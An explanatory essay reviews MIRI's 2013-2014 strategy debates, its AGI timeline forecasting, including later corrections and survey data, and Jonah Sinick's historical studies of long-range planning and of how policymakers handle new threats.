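# MIRI's strategy and forecasting essays of 2013 and 2014

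## What MIRI was trying to find out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. In 2013 and 2014 it published a series of essays and interviews on when such AI might arrive, whether anyone can plan usefully for an event decades off, how policymakers would handle it, and how much safety a mathematical proof can provide. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015, wrote most of the essays. They are short, nearly all of them blog posts, and two have "initial findings" in their titles.

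In these essays, artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called "human-level AI", means AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work that humans can do. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will exist, and a useful one gives probabilities over a range of years. MIRI used "Friendly AI" to mean a self-improving AI with humane values, and also the technical research aimed at creating one. An AI is Friendly if its goals are good for people and stay that way while it rewrites its own code.

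For most of its life before 2013, MIRI was an outreach organisation. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and until 2004 it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doing early work on Friendly AI. By 2006, as Muehlhauser recounted in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, most of its effort went into outreach, including the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. In December 2012 MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian education company, and agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over MIRI's courses in clear thinking. MIRI (2013) announced the present name on 30 January and explained that it had chosen a bland one because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere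 whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

Muehlhauser wrote most of the essays, though his main job was running MIRI. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become director that November, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff. Muehlhauser counted four of them, including himself, as operations staff, and only Yudkowsky as a researcher.

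### The April 2013 strategy

MIRI (2013) explained its new direction in April, in a post titled *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. It planned to do less public outreach, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge could do it with more prestige. It also planned to prioritise the mathematics of Friendly AI over its other research.

The post sorted that other research by purpose. Strategic research studies how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. Expository research explains clearly what specialists have already worked out but left in conversations and mailing-list archives. Muehlhauser later admitted that the boundary is fuzzy, and most of the essays do both. Friendly AI research also covered two kinds of problems: those still too poorly understood to state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, and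 those a mathematician could start on immediately.

MIRI's standard example of a problem ready for mathematicians was the "Löbian obstacle". A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acts only on proofs therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons with the same system, because it cannot prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. MIRI hoped that problems that were still confused would eventually become this precise, as the notion of information had when Claude Shannon defined it as a quantity.

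MIRI planned to spend only a minority of its 2013 budget on strategic research, though it thought more of this work would be very valuable if the quality was high. Very few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis was unwritten. MIRI also believed that its comparative advantage was in the technical side of Friendly AI, on which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else. Finally, MIRI thought technical work could interest academics more easily. Strategic work on AI is interdisciplinary and necessarily speculative, and it rests on premises that other scholars may reject, such as the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. A mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without accepting those premises. For example, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on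 a draft of one MIRI result within hours of its posting.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because MIRI and its Oxford colleagues were the ones who had not written the analysis down. MIRI expected Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, to supply much of it in a book, which came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. MIRI kept working on strategy in the meantime. Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on it.

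MIRI continued to prefer mathematics for years after Muehlhauser's directorship, and its Agent Foundations team carried on this type of work. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had closed the team.

### The objection that MIRI neglected strategy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose work on decision theory had developed around MIRI's workshops and mailing lists, thought the new priority was a mistake. The argument took place in 2013 in the comments on Dai's 2012 post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started. Dai complained of a big push to popularise Friendly AI work alongside "almost no efforts to make people more interested in strategy".

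Dai reasoned roughly that a team building a Friendly AI would have to become confident in a set of new philosophical ideas in a short time, and nobody knew how to do that. The research was therefore less likely to succeed than it seemed. It could also do harm. Someone who came for the mathematics might grow interested in AGI for its own sake, or find that the chosen problem depended on first making AI more capable. Either way, AGI would come sooner and leave less time for every other precaution. Strategy work had too few people and, as far as Dai could see, no comparable danger.

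Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. Most of MIRI's publications were about strategy, he wrote analyses and interviewed experts on it himself, and MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years. He added that new strategic insight took a lot of work. Bostrom's book had taken years and perhaps contained nothing new to insiders. Some strategic questions, such as how hard Friendly AI is compared with AGI in general, could be answered only by people who tried to build it. He also argued that if AGI was coming anyway, an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would be better than one with 40.

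Dai disputed even that, arguing that goals that are almost right may be worse than goals indifferent to people. A small error in a humane set of values could produce a world full of suffering, whereas an indifferent machine would only replace us. Muehlhauser, who had come to accept this point in an earlier exchange, agreed and said the question was how much an attempt at Friendly AI would raise the odds of such an outcome. Dai also asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the research it had popularised was dangerous. Muehlhauser proposed that they talk about it in person and never gave a written answer.

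Dai and Muehlhauser came closest to agreement on the need to write ideas down. Dai found it crazy that the best thinking on the subject existed only in the heads of two or three people, where no outsider could check it. Muehlhauser said that Dai was "preaching to the choir". He had tried many times to get Yudkowsky's and Shulman's ideas onto paper, but more pay would not have made them write faster, and sending others to take notes had mostly failed. Still, he narrowed the April post's doubts about the value of further exposition to exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase". He also promised to try publishing rougher work, beginning with a post on whether making people more intelligent would help with Friendly AI.

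Dai had the stronger argument about exposition. Muehlhauser nearly conceded this in his own review of the year, which rated exposition as more valuable for the effort than new strategic research. Dai's fear about capabilities has held up less well, because the systems that made AI powerful grew out of large neural networks trained on data and owe little to MIRI's work on logic.

### Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy

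Another critic, Holden Karnofsky, had money to direct as a co-founder of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2012 he had published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. On 27 October 2013 he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to talk about MIRI's strategy. He brought two friends with technical training, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky said at the start that the three of them often agreed among themselves that MIRI's strategy was bad, but "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." The transcript appears as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

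Yudkowsky's answer was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should. Muehlhauser said his own reasons for turning from strategy to technical research were more varied. He repeated the points about academic traction and about lessons that come only from building. He also argued that mathematics attracted the most able people more easily than strategy did, and that some of those recruits would then think about strategy too. He was already getting workshop participants to read a draft of Bostrom's book.

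The summary that MIRI (2014) published the following January lists twelve disagreements, several of which depend on facts about the future that none of the participants could know. Karnofsky expected that many of the hardest safety problems, if they proved relevant at all, would be easier to solve later with more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that development might move too fast for that, and that tools both safe and very helpful might not exist in time. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it fairly easy to get people to take useful action on safety, but Yudkowsky thought it hard. Steinhardt trusted statistical methods and doubted that logical ones would ever scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky wanted lawful reasoning and a goal that people could inspect, because a machine's past good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in new circumstances.

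Karnofsky later changed his mind. GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's research into less proven causes, became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to GiveWell's *Near-term grantmaking*; it later separated from GiveWell as a grantmaker and is now called Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky attributed his new view of AI risk mainly to the reception of *Superintelligence* and to a conference in early 2015. He had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to give them, but came to believe that most had never considered the matter. He also said MIRI was better run than before, and cited MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) as one reason for thinking that its staff did not rest their case on tiny chances of affecting enormous stakes. He did not list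 the forecasting essays among the causes of the change.

Muehlhauser then went to work for him. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), posted on 6 May, Muehlhauser announced that he had accepted a research position at GiveWell and would start on 1 June. He cited his "passion for doing research". He had been reluctant to leave a research post at MIRI when its board asked him to become director in 2011. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, succeeded him with the board's unanimous support. In *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) promised to keep helping MIRI with money and advice, and there is no sign of a quarrel. According to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*, he started there as a research analyst whose subjects included forecasting, and now leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy.

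### What MIRI published in 2013

In a post that MIRI published in February 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed its strategic and expository work from 2013. He counted nine in-depth analysis posts, fourteen short ones and sixteen interviews with experts. He also counted four papers that MIRI published itself, four aimed at journals, and four chapters, written in 2011 and 2012, in an academic book.

He wrote fifteen of the twenty-three posts, five of the in-depth ones and ten of the short ones. Yudkowsky wrote six, including "Pascal's Muggle", on how to treat tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. Kaj Sotala contributed a history of scientists who worried about the ethics of their work, and Steven Kaas a defence of giving to charities that try to prevent human extinction. The papers were by Yudkowsky, on how quickly an AI might improve itself; Katja Grace, on the pace of progress in algorithms; Sotala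 and Roman Yampolskiy, on proposals for handling AI risk; and Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, on predicting AGI from very little knowledge. Karnofsky was one of the sixteen interviewees. *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* (MIRI, 2013) covers GiveWell's methods.

Muehlhauser named five purposes for all this, and judged each by impression, since MIRI had no proper measure of results.

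| Purpose | Examples he gave | His judgement in February 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Test MIRI's assumptions and understand people who might disagree | The essays on planning and on policymakers; an interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett | Weak confirmation of some assumptions, small steps towards testing others |
| Learn things that bear on strategy | Grace's paper; an interview on the limits of computer chips | Small changes of mind only |
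| Make it easier for other researchers to contribute | Yudkowsky's and Grace's papers; the essay on planning | Too early to know |
| Build relationships with researchers | Many of the interviews | Achieved |
| Explain pieces of the outlook typical of MIRI | "When Will AI Be Created?"; a post on mathematical proof | No good measure, but frequent thanks from readers |

He wrote that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to gather new evidence that favoured one answer over another by two to one on a question such as when AGI will come. By that standard, a blog post written in a few days could hardly settle anything, and he did not claim otherwise.

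The purposes also conflict. An essay meant to test a belief should look for problems with it, while one meant to explain a belief has less reason to. Muehlhauser classed the historical essays as testing. He classed the post on proof and the essay on AI timelines as explaining, and the timelines essay drew more page views than anything else in the year's strategic and expository work. This difference matters when weighing the essays, although the interview with Morrisett did put the claims about proof to an outside expert.

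In these essays, Muehlhauser used expert opinion and technology trends to estimate when AGI might arrive. He studied long-range planning and policymakers by looking for historical cases that resembled the problem of AGI. He also reasoned through what proofs can do for safety, then checked his argument by interviewing people who build secure and safety-critical systems.

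## Expert opinion and trends on when AI will arrive

Muehlhauser posted MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* in May 2013, just after several journalists had predicted dates. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected machines as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. Muehlhauser thought nobody knew enough to be so definite. He examined the usual ways of forecasting AGI, found a fault in each, and settled on a very wide range of dates. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a guide to reading Bostrom's book alongside the essay, lists his steps.

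### The case against naming a date

Informed people's estimates of when AI would arrive ranged from a few decades to a thousand years. Muehlhauser gave little weight to the existing surveys of experts because he suspected that they had reached optimists more often than sceptics.

He also doubted that expertise helps with this kind of question. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used psychological research on expert performance to assess AI forecasting. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when it breaks into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. AGI forecasters are predicting a single event and may wait decades to find out. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found clearly in the forecasters' favour was that people expect and tolerate errors in such predictions.

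Another method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does, then extend the trend in the price of computing to find the year when that much computation becomes affordable. Muehlhauser objected that AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software looked like the bottleneck. He later gave the example that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and fended for itself outdoors.

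The remaining option was to extrapolate software progress directly, but Muehlhauser thought it was less smooth than hardware progress and hard to measure. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which MIRI published later in 2013, only partly supports this view. It found that in fields including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. The data were noisy, but most of the improvement came in small steps and was fairly smooth. This suggests that software was easier to extrapolate than Muehlhauser had thought, at least for narrow tasks with an agreed measure of success, which general intelligence lacked.

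Muehlhauser listed events that could break even a good trend. AGI might come later because of an end to Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip), a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, or a decision not to go ahead, perhaps out of concern for safety. It might come sooner if neuroscientists discovered the brain's algorithms, enhanced humans did faster research, or quantum computers helped. Development might also reach a "tipping point" at which AI became profitable enough to attract much more money.

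He proposed four ways to forecast better: state predictions as numbers, name signposts that would show which way things were going, combine many people's forecasts, and break the problem into simpler parts. MIRI (2013) followed up on 24 May with a post on numbers and combined forecasts. Its example was ACE, a forecasting programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In 2014 MIRI also began measuring the inputs to AI, with posts on computing trends, the world's computing capacity and the size of the field.

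### What the rule against confidence permits

Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be confident that AGI will come within 30 years, or that it will take more than 100. The strength of this claim depends on what "confident" means. If it means a probability of at least 70%, the level Muehlhauser used for his own range two years later, then a reasonable person in 2013 had to give less than a 70% chance to each of two outcomes: AGI arriving by 2043, and AGI arriving after 2113 or never.

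This is a loose rule. It allows someone to give 69% to AGI arriving in the next 30 years and nothing to the time after 2113, or to give 69% to a wait of more than a century and almost nothing to the next 30 years. It even allows certainty that AGI will arrive between 2043 and 2113, which Muehlhauser can hardly have meant.

The rule can be applied to a survey from the same months, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Four groups were asked for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming no major disruption to science. One group was the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. Summaries often confuse this group's answers with those of the whole sample, whose median was earlier for the 10%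 and 50% years but later for the 90% year. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, so the sample leaned towards enthusiasts in the way Muehlhauser feared.

The last two columns below come from drawing a straight line between the surveyed years.

| Answers | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance by 2043 | Chance after 2113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited researchers, median | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 39% | Under 10% |
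| Most-cited researchers, mean | 2034 | 2072 | 2168 | 19% | 33% |
| All groups, median | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 53% | Under 10% |
| All groups, mean | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 | 16% | 37% |

Every row satisfies the rule by a wide margin. The means are later than the medians because a few respondents named very distant years, and nobody could offset them by naming a year in the past. Both kinds of average leave out people who answered "never", as 16.5% of all respondents did when asked for the 90% year. Averages can also hide extreme individual answers. The most-cited researchers' 90% years had a standard deviation of 342 years, so some of these researchers probably broke the rule.

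The inventor Ray Kurzweil openly broke it, if a computer that passes the Turing test counts as AGI. Armstrong and Sotala quote his "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer will pass the test by 2029.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study and its error

Armstrong, of FHI, and Sotala also looked at past predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers working for MIRI, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, if given.

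The predicted dates for AI were often 50 years apart, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage in predicting dates. They also found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

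Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison of experts with laypeople rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", for predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. This label appeared on 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they had given their reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

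With the error corrected, the data no longer show that experts and laypeople make similar predictions. The cluster of predictions mostly remains, as Armstrong showed when he sorted the forecasters again for Grace's post. Of all predictions, 36% fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists and 27% among other AI researchers, but only 13% among everyone else, half of whom expected a wait of more than 75 years. The percentages are rough because there is so little data, but they suggest that mainly people close to the subject predict AI in "about twenty years", which is nearly the opposite of what the paper had reported.

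These differences could reflect bias, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, or knowledge, because people who work on it may see something that others miss. AI Impacts, the forecasting project where Grace worked, edited the same collection into its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which adds that people predict earlier dates in public statements than similar people do in surveys. This gap, which the 2014 reading guide puts at up to 23 years, supports Muehlhauser's worry about selection.

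### What Muehlhauser kept at Open Philanthropy

Soon after his move, Muehlhauser (2015) returned to the question in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* and answered it with "Very little." His 70% range for the arrival of HLMI was 10 to 120 years. He called even that range unstable, since he might well have said 15 to 90 years if he had forgotten his answer and been asked again.

He still had a low opinion of hardware trends and gave more reasons. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and every allowance he had seen for the difficulty of software was a guess. By one method, computing power equal to a human brain's was already available for about $3 an hour, while another put the date as late as 2087. He found it a bit interesting that these extrapolations agreed fairly well with expert surveys. But many of the experts had probably read Moravec and Kurzweil,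 so the two kinds of evidence were not independent.

Muehlhauser became less critical of surveys. He singled out the survey of the most-cited researchers as the only one that had asked AI scientists chosen by an objective standard. Müller and Bostrom had sent it in May 2013, the month of his essay. They had also pressed 17 of those who had not replied, and two then answered, both with dates earlier than the average. This is slight evidence that those who did not reply were not all sceptics. Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the survey every three to five years.

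He also defined what he was forecasting more exactly. His HLMI had to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Most forecasters gave no such definition, so some of their disagreement about dates probably came from different ideas of what they were forecasting.

In 2013, Muehlhauser noted that a tipping point in incentives, which could change the speed of AI progress, might already be happening. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had pointed out that AI had become good enough for small improvements to be worth large sums, and that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began. Muehlhauser still "confidently" predicted that there would be no HLMI within ten years. He admitted that this prediction came partly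 from his gut, and noted that the most general AI of 2015 could not yet master the whole library of Atari 2600 games.

In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether AI's history of failed predictions should make people discount new ones. He checked the original sources and found that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers had exaggerated it. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The common claim that experts have always predicted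 AGI within twenty years and always been wrong was therefore a poor reason to dismiss new forecasts.

Open Philanthropy's leadership later held similar views. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021), by then its co-chief executive, estimated the chance of AI that could automate most of the work of advancing science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. This threshold differs from Muehlhauser's. The forecast drew partly on Open Philanthropy's own reports. It leaves about a one-in-three chance that such AI does not arrive this century, so it easily satisfies the 2013 rule.

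### The claims in December 2026

AI has since improved much faster than most of these forecasters expected. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

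The claim that software was the bottleneck was partly right, because researchers had to invent ways of using faster chips. But the leading systems are neural networks that learn most of their abilities in training, and the computation behind them has grown by many orders of magnitude, far more than the number of people working on them. More computing also produces better software, because it lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that once required too much computation. Muehlhauser had seen part of this by 2016, when he noted that deep learning owed its progress to the combination of particular algorithms and graphics chips. The 2013 essay's worst mistake was to treat the difficulty of software as a reason to set hardware aside. A forecaster who followed the growth in computing would have learned something important about the direction of AI, but could not have used it to predict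 a reliable date.

The essay's distrust of experts also needs qualifying. In 2016, Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers about HLMI and 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events some six years later and judged them "just right" overall. So experts could forecast definite tasks fairly well over a few years, but AGI is much harder to predict. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2059 as the result of a similar survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

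Combining forecasts, one of Muehlhauser's remedies, has failed badly at least once. Superforecasters, who consistently win forecasting tournaments like IARPA's, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the case to argue that AI which seems decades off may arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares still decline to name a year. They share the essay's uncertainty but draw the more urgent lesson that people should act soon because nobody can tell how much time is left.

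AGI may never have a single arrival date. In *What is AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser collected several tests for it: passing as human in conversation, working out how to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree by taking classes like any other student, and doing the jobs that people are paid to do. He expected the tests to be useful even though the concept was vague. Progress on them has been uneven. Language models handle conversation and written coursework well, but the coffee test requires a capable robot, and the employment test includes manual trades. Muehlhauser warned in 2015 that by the time a machine matched people at the last few occupations, it would probably be far better than them at most others.

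A more precise definition of AGI creates other problems. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *broad timelines*, the essay's author considered dating AGI by when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The forecast would then depend on the last 1%, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons. It would also be little help with more important questions, such as the date by which alignment has to be solved.

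Forecasts still differ widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts Dario Amodei, who had sat in on the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025, Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Amodei was much more confident than the 2013 rule allowed, but that rule was advice about the evidence available then, and someone with twelve more years of evidence could reasonably be surer.

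Suppose that AGI, by some agreed definition, arrives in 2029. Kurzweil would look good, and the date would also fall within Muehlhauser's range of 10 to 120 years from 2015. But that range, spread evenly, gives each year a probability of about 0.6%, while a forecaster who had put 50% on the decade from 2025 to 2035 gave each of those years 5%. The outcome would favour the narrower forecast by about eight to one. That is strong evidence by the standard of Muehlhauser's remark that ten doctoral theses might be needed to reach two to one. It would not show that the narrower forecaster had good reasons in 2015, since they might have picked the right decade by luck.

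A long record would test the width of such ranges better. If Muehlhauser had given 70% ranges for a hundred technologies, about seventy of the outcomes should have fallen inside them; ninety-five would mean he had been too cautious, and forty that he had been overconfident. He looked for such records in a 2019 study of long-range forecasting. The rule itself is a claim about what people were entitled to believe, so it would count against the rule if a method available in 2013 had already worked on other technologies and justified 70% confidence in AGI by 2043. Extrapolating from the growth of computing power is the obvious candidate, but in 2013 nobody could say how much computing power AGI would need.

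## Historical cases on planning ahead and on policymakers

People could know roughly when AGI will arrive and still not know what to do about it decades beforehand. MIRI was betting that research done in 2013 could improve the outcome of an event perhaps half a century away, and Muehlhauser wanted someone to argue that this was a bad bet. He gave the job to Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had done similar research for GiveWell.

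In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick (2013) described the objection he would develop: even if AI is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of the century, "how on earth can we know what to do about it now"? Muehlhauser had put it more precisely in his first email, where he suggested that it might be very hard to push a specific, distant event in a good direction with a highly targeted action today. The action might have no lasting effect, fail to achieve its aim or backfire. If so, that would count against Yudkowsky's mathematical work on Friendly AI and favour broad measures that help people through any crisis, such as better decision-making institutions.

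Muehlhauser wanted historical evidence more than abstract argument, so he and Sinick listed people who had predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction. Sinick posted notes on LessWrong during July 2013. MIRI committed in advance to publishing their whole email exchange, lightly edited. This was a useful safeguard because MIRI had commissioned the research and had an interest in the answer. In September, MIRI published the initial findings as *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* Sinick had looked at only a few cases by then. MIRI drew no confident conclusions and wanted comments before going further.

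### The planning study

Sinick's most thorough case was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and three co-authors that sold 12 million copies. It used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to explore how economic growth might end. Sinick at first expected a failed prophecy of doom by people who were all 31 or younger and had no record in long-term forecasting. He changed his mind when he read the book. In *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material* (2013), he reported that both critics and admirers had misrepresented it. Its central claim was that if the use of resources keeps growing exponentially, society will probably collapse by 2100.

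Critics often objected that when a resource runs short, its price rises and people find substitutes. But the book argued that even with unlimited resources, exponential growth in their use would produce exponential growth in pollution unless people curbed it. Removing pollution becomes enormously expensive as the amount left approaches zero, so technology might not keep up, and enough pollution could itself cause a collapse.

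Sinick praised the book's care and found no important prediction that had turned out wrong, although nobody in 2013 could check a conditional claim about 2100. He already knew of Graham Turner's 2008 comparison of the model's scenarios with data, which found the best match with the "standard run", a scenario that ends in collapse. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, instead found the closest match with two other scenarios. Both showed growth halting within about a decade, but only one went on to collapse. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data, which reduced its total error by 18%. The adjusted model still ended in collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

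None of these checks settles much. Herrington noted that the scenarios often differed little up to 2020 and diverge strongly only afterwards, so a good fit to past data cannot show which one is right. Nebel and colleagues kept the model's basic structure, which produces a collapse under most assumptions.

The case of Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who predicted global warming in 1896, is more instructive for anyone planning to act, because it shows how a well-informed plan can backfire. His equation relating temperature to carbon dioxide is still in use, but he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. If people had trusted him and burned more fuel for humanitarian reasons, they would probably have done harm.

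Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned after the Second World War that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a depression far worse than that of the 1930s. He took his worries to union leaders, with little result. In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), Sinick pointed out that American unemployment was around 6% in Wiener's time and around 7% in later decades. He thought Wiener had relied on one argument that seemed strong and had neglected economics, which predicts that workers displaced from one industry move to another. MIRI added in its summary that Wiener "doesn't seem to have updated much in response to incoming evidence".

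Wei Dai, who had already criticised MIRI's neglect of strategy, asked what that evidence was. Sinick had relied largely on one recent paper about Wiener, while Dai had read Wiener's own writings. Wiener's prediction there was also conditional: once machines could do the routine work of the brain, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Finding work in another industry doesn't help such a person if machines can do every job the person can do, for less than the person needs to live on. Dai found no date for the prediction, and in a 1960 article on the social consequences of these machines Wiener no longer mentioned unemployment.

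Sinick replied that he no longer remembered what he had been thinking and might not have had good reasons for the remark. His best guess was that it came from a strong prior that people in general do not seek out other views and try to understand them. Dai objected that the project was meant to collect evidence and that readers would take its conclusions for findings. Sinick answered that checking every statement in such a long exchange would have taken too much time. He also thought the dispute mattered little, because on either reading Wiener's case did not show that predicting AI was impossible. Dai was right about the standard of evidence, since the remark was one of the study's main conclusions about Wiener and stayed in MIRI's post. The prediction remains open, because machines still cannot do everything an average worker can.

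Sinick set several other cases aside. In 1936 the physicist Leo Szilard had assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction in a way meant to keep it from the Nazis. Sinick did not find this foresight impressive, since anything that releases so much energy can obviously serve as a weapon, and Szilard, a Jewish refugee, had good reason to distrust a regime already in power. Sinick wanted a few large predictions, but Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety made many small, technical ones. Sinick could not connect Cold War plans to how the Cold War ended, and he thought China's one-child policy would take a great many hours to assess.

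Sinick found no source or contact to confirm the most promising story. The economist Lant Pritchett had told GiveWell that a think tank the Ford Foundation set up in India seemed useless for ten years, then helped the country recover from its 1991 financial crisis, with benefits in the trillions of dollars. If true, the story would support the broad measures that Muehlhauser had contrasted with Friendly AI research, because the think tank spread economic ideas in general rather than preparing for that crisis.

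Readers on LessWrong worried about how Sinick and Muehlhauser had chosen the cases, because people remember predictions that were prescient or influential, and the ratio of successes to failures in such a list therefore means very little. Sinick said that he was not simply counting successes and failures. Another reader suggested choosing a field and studying every long-term prediction in it, for example in the first hundred results of a database search.

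More basically, none of the three finished cases tests Muehlhauser's proposition. Meadows and her colleagues made no detailed policy recommendations, most people ignored Arrhenius, and the unions did not act on Wiener's warning. Sinick learned something about how people predict, but he had no case in which someone carried out a targeted plan with a known result.

### The policymaker study

The second September study, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), applied the same method to a different question. Muehlhauser and Sinick listed six features of AGI that a useful historical comparison should share, then compared each case with the list. The table gives their assessments of the 2008 financial crisis, which they considered informative, and the eradication of smallpox, which they did not.

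| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | Similar, though financial crises recur with some regularity | Different: the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world may have very little experience of it | Partly similar: the crisis was new in degree more than in kind | Partly similar: nobody had eradicated a disease, but several countries had eliminated smallpox at home |
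| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Fairly similar, though the coordination was national | Similar in difficulty, but under very different conditions |
| Preparation may take much careful work in advance | Unknown: Sinick had not looked deeply enough | Partly similar: most of the work came before the campaign began |
| Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partly similar: reputations were at stake, but hardly any lives | Partly similar: countries free of smallpox could save the cost of vaccination, about $100 million in the United States in 1968 |
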